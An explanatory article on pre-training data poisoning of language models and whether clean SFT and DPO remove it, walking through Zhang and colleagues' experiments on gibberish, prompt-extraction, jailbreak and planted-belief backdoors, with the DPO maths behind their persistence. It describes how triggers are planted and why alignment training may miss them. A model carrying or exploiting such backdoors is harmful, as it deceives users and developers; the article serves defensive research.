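# Can preference optimisation on clean data remove pre-training poisoning?

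## What is pre-training poisoning, and what does post-training do?

Pre-training poisoning is an attack on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker plants documents in the text from which the model first learns language, so that the finished model will behave in some way its developer does not want. After pre-training, the developer trains the model much further on more carefully chosen data. This post-training usually includes preference optimisation, in which the model trains on pairs of replies and becomes more likely to produce the preferred kind. Developers rely on post-training to make a model helpful and to make it refuse dangerous requests, and they may also hope that it removes the effects of poisoning. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly by poisoning models from the start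 of training, giving them ordinary post-training on clean data, and checking which effects of the poisoning remain.

### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, the corpus. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text. The resulting model continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer, or it may write several more questions, because lists of questions also occur on the web.

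The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training recipes, which most companies keep private, so its Olmo 3 models give a fair idea of the quantities involved. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters removed pages that came from blocklisted sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English. After duplicates were removed as well, 9.7 billion web documents remained. The final corpus draws on that pool and adds academic papers, code and some smaller sources. It holds 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens, with 76% of the tokens coming from web pages. Reading one document a second without stopping, a person would need more than 120 years to finish.

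So programs vet the pages, mostly by checking for signs of poor quality. A fluent page that makes a false claim may not show any of these signs. The developer also doesn't know who wrote most of the pages, or why. This is what Zhang and colleagues mean when they call pre-training data "to some degree unverifiable".

Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. (Olmo 3 has two shorter stages in between, one rich in mathematics and code and one in long documents, but its developers count both as part of building the base model.) Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies to prompts. SFT also teaches the chat template, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The SFT set for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without writing out a long chain of reasoning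 contains 2,152,112 examples, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026).

The next stage is preference optimisation. Its most common form in open recipes is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the model directly on the pairs while measuring its change against a frozen copy, the reference model. The same Olmo 3 version has 259,922 pairs at this stage. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) counts 26,706 of them, about a tenth, as safety pairs, which teach the model to refuse dangerous requests while still answering innocent ones that contain alarming words. Far more pairs concern following instructions precisely. Many pairs set a strong model's reply against a weak model's reply to the same prompt.

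Newer recipes add a third step, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The program compares mathematics answers with known solutions and runs tests on code. Ettinger and colleagues used 171,950 prompts in this step for the direct-answer version, including some open-ended chat that another language model marked.

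There are about 1,500 pre-training documents for every item in the three post-training sets combined. This difference in scale is the main reason developers can curate post-training data but can barely inspect pre-training data. But post-training data is curated only by comparison. Other language models wrote many of the replies in Olmo 3's post-training data, and some of its prompts come from logs of real conversations. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Zhang and colleagues had to screen the publicly available safety data they used, because some of the replies marked as preferred were unsafe.

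The experiments on pre-training poisoning set this worry aside by using clean post-training data, which contains none of the attacker's documents. This favours the developer, so if an implanted behaviour survives, there is little reason to expect that post-training on contaminated data would have removed it.

### Backdoors, triggers and the four behaviours

Some poisoning changes a model's behaviour for all users. Much of the research concerns a narrower kind, the backdoor, which is an implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally without the trigger, so its scores on standard benchmarks look normal too.

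The poisoning rate is the share of training tokens that the attacker controls, though some researchers prefer to count documents. Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.1% for most of their work, which means the attacker supplies a billion tokens in every trillion. Attacks can succeed with much less. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test prompts on which the implanted behaviour appears.

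Zhang and colleagues chose four behaviours, and later work has mostly started from these. The crudest is the denial-of-service backdoor. If a user asks whether a character in a short story is happy, sad or confused, and the prompt contains the trigger, the model returns a string of random letters and symbols. The attacker might even be a publisher who puts the trigger on its own web pages so that chatbots cannot use them.

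A second backdoor, which the researchers call context extraction, makes the model repeat its prompt. In many companies' products, the prompt includes private instructions placed before the user's message. If a user asks such a product for the capital of France and adds the trigger, the model replies with those instructions.

The jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. For example, a model with safety training should refuse to write a speech that vilifies an ethnic group, but the attacker wants the trigger to make it write the speech. This behaviour is the closest to what safety training is meant to prevent, since the backdoor must override refusals that the model learned in post-training.

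Unlike the other three, belief manipulation has no trigger and is therefore not a backdoor. The poison changes the model's answers on a topic for every user who raises it, so an ordinary user can encounter it by accident. For example, one poisoned model output the false claim that California has a larger area than Texas. Others were biased towards one brand of printer over another, which an attacker could have a commercial motive to cause.

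Researchers have since tried other behaviours. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German when a trigger appears. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that act as agents and run commands on a user's computer. The implanted behaviour in that study is running a harmful command.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

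A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and know, and the results of a poisoning experiment mean little without one. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can add documents with any content to the pre-training corpus, up to a fixed budget. The documents appear at random positions, so the attacker cannot ensure that the model trains on them last, when they might have a stronger effect. The attacker does not know the model's architecture or its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and has no control over post-training.

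Hu and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions and list more of what the attacker lacks: the mixture of clean data, the chat template, the instructions the model will be given in use, and the software that will connect it to a computer. In both experiments, the researchers kept the finished assistant's chat template out of the poisoned documents. A backdoor that appears after post-training has therefore carried over to a format those documents never used. This makes the attacker's task harder than it would be if the poison could imitate that format.

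Other researchers have studied attacks that tamper with post-training data. Zhang and colleagues accept that these attacks are more potent but argue that they are less practical, because developers often check their private alignment data by hand and curate it heavily, while a pre-training corpus is too large for anyone to verify fully.

### How researchers tell whether the poison is still there

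The basic method is to train two models in the same way, except that only one corpus contains the poison. Researchers then take four measurements by testing each model with and without the trigger, on prompts that do not appear in the poisoned documents.

| | Trigger in the prompt | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned model** | How often the implanted behaviour appears (the ASR) | Whether the behaviour leaks into ordinary use |
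| **Unpoisoned model** | Whether the trigger text would upset any model | How often the behaviour occurs anyway |

The lower left cell provides a baseline that is easy to neglect. A run of strange characters might confuse even an unpoisoned model, and a harmful request sometimes gets past its safety training. Only the increase in failures over the unpoisoned model can be attributed to the poison. Belief manipulation has no trigger to vary, so the test depends entirely on comparing the two models. An unpoisoned model may also get a geography question wrong or prefer one brand of printer. In some experiments, Souly and colleagues also test a string that resembles the trigger, to see how precisely the model has learned the association.

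Zhang and colleagues measure each behaviour differently. To detect gibberish, they use perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a second language model assigns to the average token. They count a reply as gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100, meaning the second model gave the average token less than a 1% chance. For context extraction, they measure how much of the prompt the poisoned model repeats, and for jailbreaks, they use a safety classifier to judge the replies. For beliefs, they check whether the poisoned model assigns a higher probability to the attacker's prepared answer or to its opposite, without sampling any replies.

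The figures are therefore not interchangeable, and even two attack success rates may measure different things. Hu and colleagues mainly report a rate that gives the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counts the attack as successful if any attempt is bad. They argue that an agent in wide use will meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one hit. That is a fair reason, but allowing 32 attempts raises the rate considerably. If a behaviour appeared on 5% of single attempts, independently and at the same rate for every prompt, the 32-attempt figure would be about 81%.

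Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with the unpoisoned model. Even a small effect meets this definition, so the size of the effect matters whenever a backdoor is said to persist. A behaviour that no longer appears in tests may be gone, or post-training may only have suppressed it, in which case its cause remains in the model and the behaviour can return.

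Hu and colleagues take all these measurements before and after every stage of training to learn what each stage does, but the first results are hard to interpret. Their poisoned models rarely show the behaviour straight after pre-training, because the tests use a chat template that the models have not yet learned. SFT on clean data teaches them the template, and the behaviour they learned in pre-training then appears. A low score on a pre-trained model is therefore weak evidence that the poison failed. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with most of their attacks, which are set in conversations, and they report sample outputs instead of scores for their pre-trained models.

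The problem largely doesn't apply to backdoors that produce gibberish, because researchers can check whether a model's text is fluent at any point in pre-training, when the model only continues text. Souly and colleagues chose the denial-of-service backdoor for their largest experiments for this reason.

The jailbreak backdoor is hard to measure before safety training for a reason beyond format. A pre-trained model has not learned to refuse, so it tends to continue a harmful text whether or not it was poisoned or the trigger is present. A measurable difference between the poisoned and clean models can appear only after safety training has taught both to refuse, but that training might also remove the backdoor. If the poisoned model then refuses as reliably as the clean one, the training may have erased a working backdoor, or the model may never have learned one properly, and the final score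 is not enough to tell which.

The developer does not know the trigger, and so cannot write training examples that show the model how to behave when it appears. If the trigger is a rare string, thousands of clean conversations and preference pairs will not contain it, so the backdoor will stay inactive during training on them. The question is whether such training still removes the behaviour that the trigger activates.

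## Why would training on clean data remove an implanted behaviour?

A developer who does not know the trigger may still expect post-training to disable a backdoor. The argument for this is short:

1. Alignment, the part of post-training that aims to make a model helpful and safe, makes harmful replies and useless replies less likely.
2. Complying with a harmful request is harmful, and answering an ordinary question with gibberish is useless.
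3. So good alignment should remove both the jailbreak backdoor and the denial-of-service backdoor.

Training on clean data could remove an implanted behaviour even if developers know nothing about the attack. When developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, they don't list every phrasing, because they expect refusal to carry over from the phrasings in the data to the rest. On this view, a harmful request containing a trigger is another phrasing, so the model should refuse it too.

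Ordinary pre-training gives the argument some support, since web text is full of material that nobody wants a chatbot to imitate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to know about the misconception, but does not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. Similarly, a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes and still write good code. The paper describes the task as selecting the desired behaviour from the model's "very wide knowledge and abilities". If preference optimisation can do this for the many bugs and misconceptions on the web, a further 0.1% of bad text might seem to present no special difficulty.

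Programming mistakes and popular misconceptions come up in answers to ordinary prompts, so people can notice them and mark them down. They can't do this for a backdoor, which doesn't show up in those answers. Selecting against a behaviour is also weaker than deleting it, because a coding assistant trained to avoid mistakes retains information about what they look like.

The conclusion also depends on what "good" alignment means. If it means whatever training removes harmful behaviour, the conclusion is true by definition. No experiment could count against it, because any backdoor that survived would only show that the alignment had not been good, so we could not use it to predict anything about a particular model.

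To predict whether good alignment will remove a backdoor, we have to define good alignment without mentioning the backdoor. One way is to name a training recipe, since an experiment could then show that the recipe fails to remove a jailbreak backdoor. Zhang and colleagues follow the general plan that Meta published for its Llama 3 models. They first train with SFT on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of helpful conversations, and on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference pairs. They then apply DPO to the same two datasets.

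Alignment could also be called good when the model passes standard tests of helpfulness and refusal. A developer can run these tests, but a poisoned model may pass them too. The argument then reduces to the empirical claim that training which works on ordinary prompts also works on triggered ones. The formulas for SFT and DPO show how much the argument depends on this claim.

### What SFT and DPO act on

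SFT adjusts the model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing on the training examples. In the form that Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, use, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example reply to it, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the set of these prompt-reply pairs. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training changes. The probability that the model gives to reply $y$ after prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the example replies become more probable.

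SFT data contains no replies marked as bad, but training on it still makes bad replies less likely. The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt must add up to one, so when the example reply gains probability, the other replies, including gibberish, lose it.

DPO data does include a bad reply for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat the model as implicitly giving every reply a reward:

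$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The fraction compares the reply's probability now with its probability in the reference model, so a value of 2 means the reply has become twice as likely. The developer chooses $\beta$, a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference, with larger values keeping it closer. Write $y_w$ for the preferred reply and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The loss is

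$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The average is over the preference pairs, and the function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the reference model.

The gradient of this loss is

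$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The average is again over the preference pairs. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction of parameter change that most quickly increases the quantity after it. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, and the two minus signs cancel, so each step makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely.

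The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ gives a large weight to pairs the model ranks incorrectly and a small weight to pairs it ranks correctly. When DPO starts, the model and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight falls to about 0.12 when the preferred reply leads by 2 in implicit reward, and to below 0.02 when it leads by 4. The training signal therefore fades as the model learns to rank the training pairs correctly, regardless of how it behaves on other prompts.

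Every $x$ in these formulas is a clean prompt. Suppose two models give the same replies to every clean prompt, but when the trigger appears, one produces gibberish and the other a sensible answer. Their SFT losses are equal, as are their DPO losses if both start from the same reference model. Neither loss therefore favours the model without the backdoor.

### From clean prompts to triggered prompts

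Training on clean data can still change what happens on triggered prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Suppose the developer takes one DPO step on a single clean pair. Let $x^*$ be a triggered prompt and $y^*$ some reply to it. As long as the step is small, the effect on that reply is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x^*)\approx \eta\,\beta\,w\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x^*)\cdot\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

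where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $w$ is the weight $\sigma(\cdot)$ from the gradient. The dot is an inner product, a measure of how far two directions agree. If the parameter changes that make refusal more likely on a clean request also make it more likely on a triggered request, the product is positive and the training carries over. If the two sets of changes have nothing to do with each other, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. SFT works in the same way, except that the bracket contains only the term for the example reply.

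Clean pairs contain no trigger, so they can affect the model's behaviour on triggered prompts only through generalisation. There are decent reasons to expect a good deal of it. A trigger may take up only a few tokens in a prompt of several hundred, and the model processes the rest much as it would without the trigger. Models also generalise widely from post-training data in other respects. If they did not, two million examples would be of little help with users' questions, nearly all of which differ from every example.

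Training on clean data might not remove the behaviour, because the poison trained the model on cases in which a few trigger tokens change the reply completely. Clean safety data fits the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests unless the trigger appears" equally well. An unpoisoned model would have no reason to learn the exception, but a poisoned model may have learned it already, and clean data that never includes the trigger contains no evidence that the exception is wrong.

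An implanted behaviour might also disappear through forgetting, because long training on new material can degrade what a model learned earlier. Forgetting could remove both false beliefs and gibberish, since it doesn't depend on anyone having judged the behaviour to be bad. It can also remove useful knowledge, so developers try to limit how much post-training changes the model.

In DPO, the reference model imposes that limit. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference whenever it is available. They keep the trained model near it because the learned reward is accurate only for text similar to what people compared, and because a model free to move anywhere might collapse onto a handful of high-scoring replies. These precautions make sense for a clean model, but after pre-training poisoning, the SFT model has itself been trained from a poisoned one. Clean SFT may have weakened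 the backdoor, but whatever remains is part of the reference. A model does not depart from the reference by continuing to produce gibberish at the same rate.

### A worked example

The size of the effect depends on the reward, and a simple calculation shows how. DPO derives from an older objective, which is to earn as much reward as possible while paying a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. When the reward $r(x,y)$ is known for every prompt and reply, the best possible model has an exact formula:

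$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". In this ideal form, preference optimisation multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the reference model answers a triggered prompt with gibberish 90% of the time and with a normal reply otherwise, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that all gibberish replies have one reward and all normal replies another. The margin is the normal reward minus the gibberish reward. The odds of gibberish start at 9 to 1, and the formula divides them by $\exp(\text{margin}/\beta)$.

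| Margin for the normal reply | Odds divided by | New odds of gibberish | Share of replies that are gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 to 1 | about 77% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 0.06 to 1 | about 6% |

With no margin, DPO does not affect the poison, and with a margin of 0.1 the attack still works. At 0.5 the backdoor mostly fails, but an attacker who tries 32 times still has about an 85% chance of seeing gibberish at least once, assuming independent attempts. A margin of about 0.68 reduces the backdoor's success rate to 1%, and no finite margin reduces it to zero.

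$\beta$ matters as much as the margin. If the developer had set $\beta$ to 0.5, a margin of 0.5 would leave gibberish at 77%. A small $\beta$ lets a learned preference move the model further from the reference model, which helps only if the preference covers triggered prompts.

These figures are encouraging because a moderate margin is enough to break most of the attack. But the formula assumes a reward for every prompt, including triggered ones, while a developer has a finite set of pairs, all on clean prompts. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes neither the preferences between those replies nor the best model, so only differences between replies to the same prompt matter. A pair can therefore provide evidence that a sensible answer beats a bad one on its own prompt, but it does not determine the margin on a triggered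 prompt.

The margin on triggered prompts will be as large as on clean ones if the model generalises completely, but it could be near zero if the model treats triggered prompts as a separate case. The data does not determine which will happen, and a real training run may also stop well short of the ideal optimum. The worked example is best read as turning an assumption about generalisation into a success rate.

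### Reinforcement learning

DPO can push down only the rejected replies in its dataset, and whatever resembles them. Reinforcement learning does not have that restriction, because the model writes the replies during training. In the version that Sanderson and colleagues study, known as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a separate reward model first learns from preference pairs how to score replies. The language model then trains to maximise

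$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the collection of training prompts, and $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the model $\pi$ itself generates the reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from the SFT model's.

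Reinforcement learning penalises only what the model produces in training. If the model produced gibberish during PPO, the reward model would presumably give it a low score, even if no preference pair included gibberish. But the model does not produce the triggered behaviour when no training prompt contains the trigger, and more attempts at the same clean prompts will not help. PPO's penalty term also measures change from the SFT model, which is itself poisoned.

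Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has the same limitation. Some methods also score each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt earns the same mark. A behaviour that appeared on every attempt could therefore persist even if the trigger occurred in training.

Clean training data might contain the trigger by accident if the trigger is made of common text. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning would then directly train how the model responds to it. Besides a rare string, Hu and colleagues test a trigger that can arise naturally in a user's work, so the attacker does not need to insert it later. Such a trigger is much more likely than a rare string to appear in clean data by accident.

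### What to expect for each behaviour

The original argument treats harmful and useless replies alike. The formulas suggest that the outcome depends on how much the clean data has in common with the triggered prompt and the unwanted reply. The claims that follow are predictions to test in experiments.

The jailbreak backdoor should be the easiest to remove. Safety data contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, and DPO pairs may include a compliant answer as the rejected reply. The backdoor's requests and unwanted replies therefore resemble the clean data, and only the trigger is new. The resemblance is even closer in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who took the harmful requests in their poison from HH-RLHF, the dataset that also supplied their clean safety examples. A real attacker's requests might resemble the developer's data less.

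The order of training also favours the developer. A pre-trained model has not yet learned to refuse requests, so the poison has no refusals to make an exception to. When SFT later teaches refusal, the model may still process triggered and untriggered requests in much the same way, so refusal could spread to both. If an attacker planted the backdoor alongside or after refusals, the contrast between the two kinds of request would be clearer from the start. A capable model could still learn the exception from the poison alone and keep it through safety training.

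The denial-of-service backdoor should be harder to remove. Clean data contains the ordinary questions it responds to, but ordinary preference pairs contain little or no gibberish to reject. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model writes both replies to each prompt and people mark the better one. If the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, both replies will be readable. Ready-made preference datasets presumably contain very little gibberish too. Their rejected replies have milder faults, such as being vague or ignoring part of the question, and learning to avoid those may do little to stop the model from producing random characters.

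Unlike the jailbreak case, this one has a contrast from the start. Pre-training makes a model write fluent text after almost any prompt, so poison that shows random characters after a trigger teaches a sharp exception. Clean training is most likely to remove this exception if thousands of clean examples strengthen the general tendency to answer in fluent text, and that tendency extends to triggered prompts. This could happen even if no preference pair has gibberish as its rejected response, but the losses don't guarantee it.

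The original argument does not apply well to context extraction, in which the model repeats its prompt. A helpful assistant must be able to quote a passage when a user asks for it, so post-training should preserve the ability to copy text. Some preference pairs may reject useless replies that merely repeat the question, but few are likely to concern the disclosure of private instructions. Post-training should therefore do little to discourage copying after a trigger, and this backdoor should survive as well.

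Some implanted behaviours are harmless and useful only to the person who planted them. For example, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt as a way to trace who had used a dataset. It left the response's robustness to post-training for future work. Alignment training is not designed to remove such a response, so if it disappeared, forgetting would be a more likely cause than a learned preference against it.

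Clean post-training shows an agent model how to use tools and which commands complete a task. A harmful command would clearly be a mistake by the standard of that data, but the data lacks the prompts that would trigger one. Hu and colleagues give another reason to expect the implanted behaviour to survive. Poisoned data may teach a model a false rule about what to do in a situation, rather than a form of reply to imitate. They suggest that clean training could then teach the model to use its tools without correcting that rule, so it would become a more competent agent and still follow the rule when the situation arose.

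The same reasoning applies more directly to belief manipulation, because a planted belief has no trigger and any training example on the same topic can correct it. But a few hundred thousand preference pairs are spread over every subject that users raise, and nothing in them contradicts a planted claim about the areas of California and Texas unless one of the pairs compares those areas. A person comparing two replies might also prefer the false one if it is well written and they don't check it.

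General training in honesty may not do much to remove a planted false belief. Training a model to prefer accurate replies to inaccurate ones could encourage it to state what it has learned as true, including the false claim. If the planted belief is a preference between two brands of printer, there may be no agreed answer to train towards. Clean post-training should therefore leave most planted beliefs in place. A developer who found out about one could write examples to correct it, but no one can do this for a trigger they have never seen.

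## What happened when poisoned models were given SFT and DPO?

Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test, training poisoned models from scratch. Earlier researchers had imitated pre-training poisoning by fine-tuning finished models on bad data, which takes far less compute but may work differently. Gibberish, prompt repetition and planted beliefs all persisted through clean SFT and DPO. The jailbreak backdoor did not produce more harmful replies than an unpoisoned model gives, but this is weaker evidence that SFT and DPO removed the backdoor than it appears. The researchers changed their explanation of the result between their October 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

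### The models

The team used the public code for OLMo, the model family that includes Olmo 3, to build models of five sizes: 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of OLMo's original corpus. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of those tokens, or roughly 100 million.

Each poisoned model received poison for only one behaviour. The team also tried three lower doses of the gibberish poison, which made seven poisoned versions of the corpus in total. They trained one model of each of five sizes on each version, for 35 pre-training runs, plus unpoisoned runs for comparison. With one run per combination, small real differences are hard to tell from luck, though agreement between the five sizes is somewhat reassuring.

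The amount of training text roughly follows a rule of thumb that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. All five model sizes got the same amount of text, so the smallest had about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14. Developers now train on much more text than the rule suggests, and the Olmo 3 corpus is about 59 times as large as the one used here.

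The short training left the models less capable than fully trained ones. The unpoisoned 7B model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, whereas the fully trained OLMo models scored 63% at 7B and 56% at 1B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the unpoisoned 7B model scored 25%, about what guessing achieves with four options. Zhang and colleagues consider their models reasonable approximations of fully trained ones. That seems fair for simple behaviours such as printing random characters, but less so for answering a dangerous request in detail.

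The team used Llama-Guard-2, a safety classifier from Meta, to remove unsafe replies from HH-RLHF before post-training and later to score the jailbreak test. If the classifier misses a kind of harmful reply, those replies could therefore stay in the training data and also go uncounted in the test. This limitation applies to both the poisoned and unpoisoned models, so it should matter little when comparing them.

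### Gibberish

To test the denial-of-service backdoor, the team took instructions from a public collection called Unnatural Instructions, added the trigger to each and sampled a reply. They then used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model of Meta's, to score the reply's perplexity, for which the usual formula is

$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(y_i\mid y_{<i})\right)$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th of the reply's $n$ tokens, $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $q$ is the probability that the judging model gives to the token. Ordinary English scores far below the team's threshold of 100 and strings of random characters far above it, so the result should hardly depend on where exactly the line falls.

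After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, their replies were as fluent as those of the unpoisoned models. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference between poisoned and unpoisoned models on the eight benchmarks.

The clean data lacked the trigger and probably contained almost no gibberish for DPO to reject. It is unclear which of these mattered more, because the team did not try adding gibberish to the rejected replies. At least for these models, learning to answer fluently in general did not carry over to triggered prompts and displace the backdoor.

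### How much did DPO contribute?

The team tested the models after SFT and again after DPO, so each size has four rates to compare. Let $P$ be the share of triggered prompts on which a poisoned model shows the behaviour, and $U$ the share for an unpoisoned model. The change that DPO makes to the effect of the poison is then

$$D=(P_{\text{DPO}}-U_{\text{DPO}})-(P_{\text{SFT}}-U_{\text{SFT}})$$

where the subscript gives the last stage of training. A negative $D$ means that DPO weakened the effect. The unpoisoned rates have to be in the formula because DPO also changes models that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that unsafe replies fall from 30% to 10% in the poisoned model and from 28% to 8% in the unpoisoned one. It would be easy to credit DPO with removing two-thirds of a backdoor, but $D$ is zero. The whole fall is ordinary safety training.

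Zhang and colleagues present these rates as bar charts, and the only gibberish rate they state in the text is "up to 100%" after alignment. They conclude that the backdoor persists through both stages. However, when the rate is this close to 100%, DPO can greatly reduce the odds of gibberish while barely changing the rate. If a model produced gibberish on 99.99% of triggered prompts after SFT, and DPO then divided the odds of gibberish by 100, the new rate would be about 99%. The two rates would look the same on a bar chart. In the earlier example with $\beta$ at 0.1, dividing the odds by 100 requires a margin of about 0.46, which is a substantial learned preference for normal replies.

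DPO did not come close to removing the gibberish backdoor, though it may have weakened the backdoor by an amount too small for these tests to detect. Hu and colleagues measured an agent backdoor after every stage and found that DPO left its success rate essentially unchanged.

### Repeated prompts

For context extraction, the team found the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both the prompt and the reply, in the same order but possibly with gaps, and divided its length by the length of the prompt. Since an attacker can ask again, they took the best of several attempts:

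$$L_k=\max_{j\le k}\frac{\text{LCS}(x,y_j)}{|x|}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $|x|$ its length, $y_j$ the $j$-th reply and $\text{LCS}$ the length of the longest common sequence. The number of attempts, $k$, goes up to 10.

A sample from the 7B model before post-training shows how leakage is measured. The prompt introduces a reading exercise in 39 words, and the model repeats the first 15 and the last 9, so the leakage counted in words is 24/39, or about 62%. The paper calls the copying exact, but the printed sample omits the middle 15 words. The printed sample from after SFT and DPO is at least as good for the attacker, because the model reproduces a longer prompt and then rambles about the purpose of the question.

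The comparison for prompt extraction is tougher than for gibberish. The team attacked the unpoisoned models with a handcrafted request designed to make a model reveal its prompt, rather than giving them the same trigger. The backdoor was less effective than this attack on the 604M model but more effective on larger models, where the gap widened as the attacker made more attempts. The 604M result does not mean that post-training removed the backdoor, because a small model could leak more with the trigger than without it and still leak less than a clean model under a well-designed attack.

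Context extraction was also the only behaviour for which model size clearly mattered. Zhang and colleagues suggested in their preprint that larger models might pick up malicious patterns more readily during pre-training. In the ICLR version, they suggest more cautiously that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. This second explanation doesn't require larger models to learn the poison more readily, since a small model may be unable to copy a long prompt accurately however well it has learned what the trigger means.

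### Planted beliefs

The team chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things that differ in some factual respect. They picked the favourite in each product pair at random but favoured the wrong answer in every factual pair, so that poisoned models learned, for example, that Europe is larger than Africa and that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, with one answer favouring each side. The team used 40 of each pair's questions in the poison and kept the other 10 for testing.

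The team counted how often a model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite, then subtracted the same figure for an unpoisoned model. For products, that figure would be about half even if the model had no view, because the team picked the favourites at random.

After both SFT and DPO, the poisoned models consistently favoured the planted answers more than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. The shift is much smaller than for gibberish, and the paper plots it on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points. If an unpoisoned model favours the planted answer about 50% of the time, poisoning it to do so every time would be a shift of about 50 points. So the poison changed the models' preferences on some questions but not on many others.

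Even a partial shift can show up in fluent, confident text. The 7B model that ranked California as larger than Texas gave invented areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. Texas is more than twice as large as the model's figure for it.

The test has two limits. Its ten questions concern the same pairs as the poison, so they show that the belief carries over to new wording, but not whether a model that has learned to favour one firm's printers also favours its laptops. The test also only shows which of two prepared sentences the model assigns a higher probability to, and the model might actually have replied with something else, such as advice to consider one's needs. However, the printed samples suggest that the models at least sometimes assert the planted claim outright.

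### Smaller doses

Pre-training is expensive, so the team tested lower poisoning rates only for gibberish, their most effective attack. They pre-trained new models of all five sizes at each rate, then applied SFT and DPO as before.

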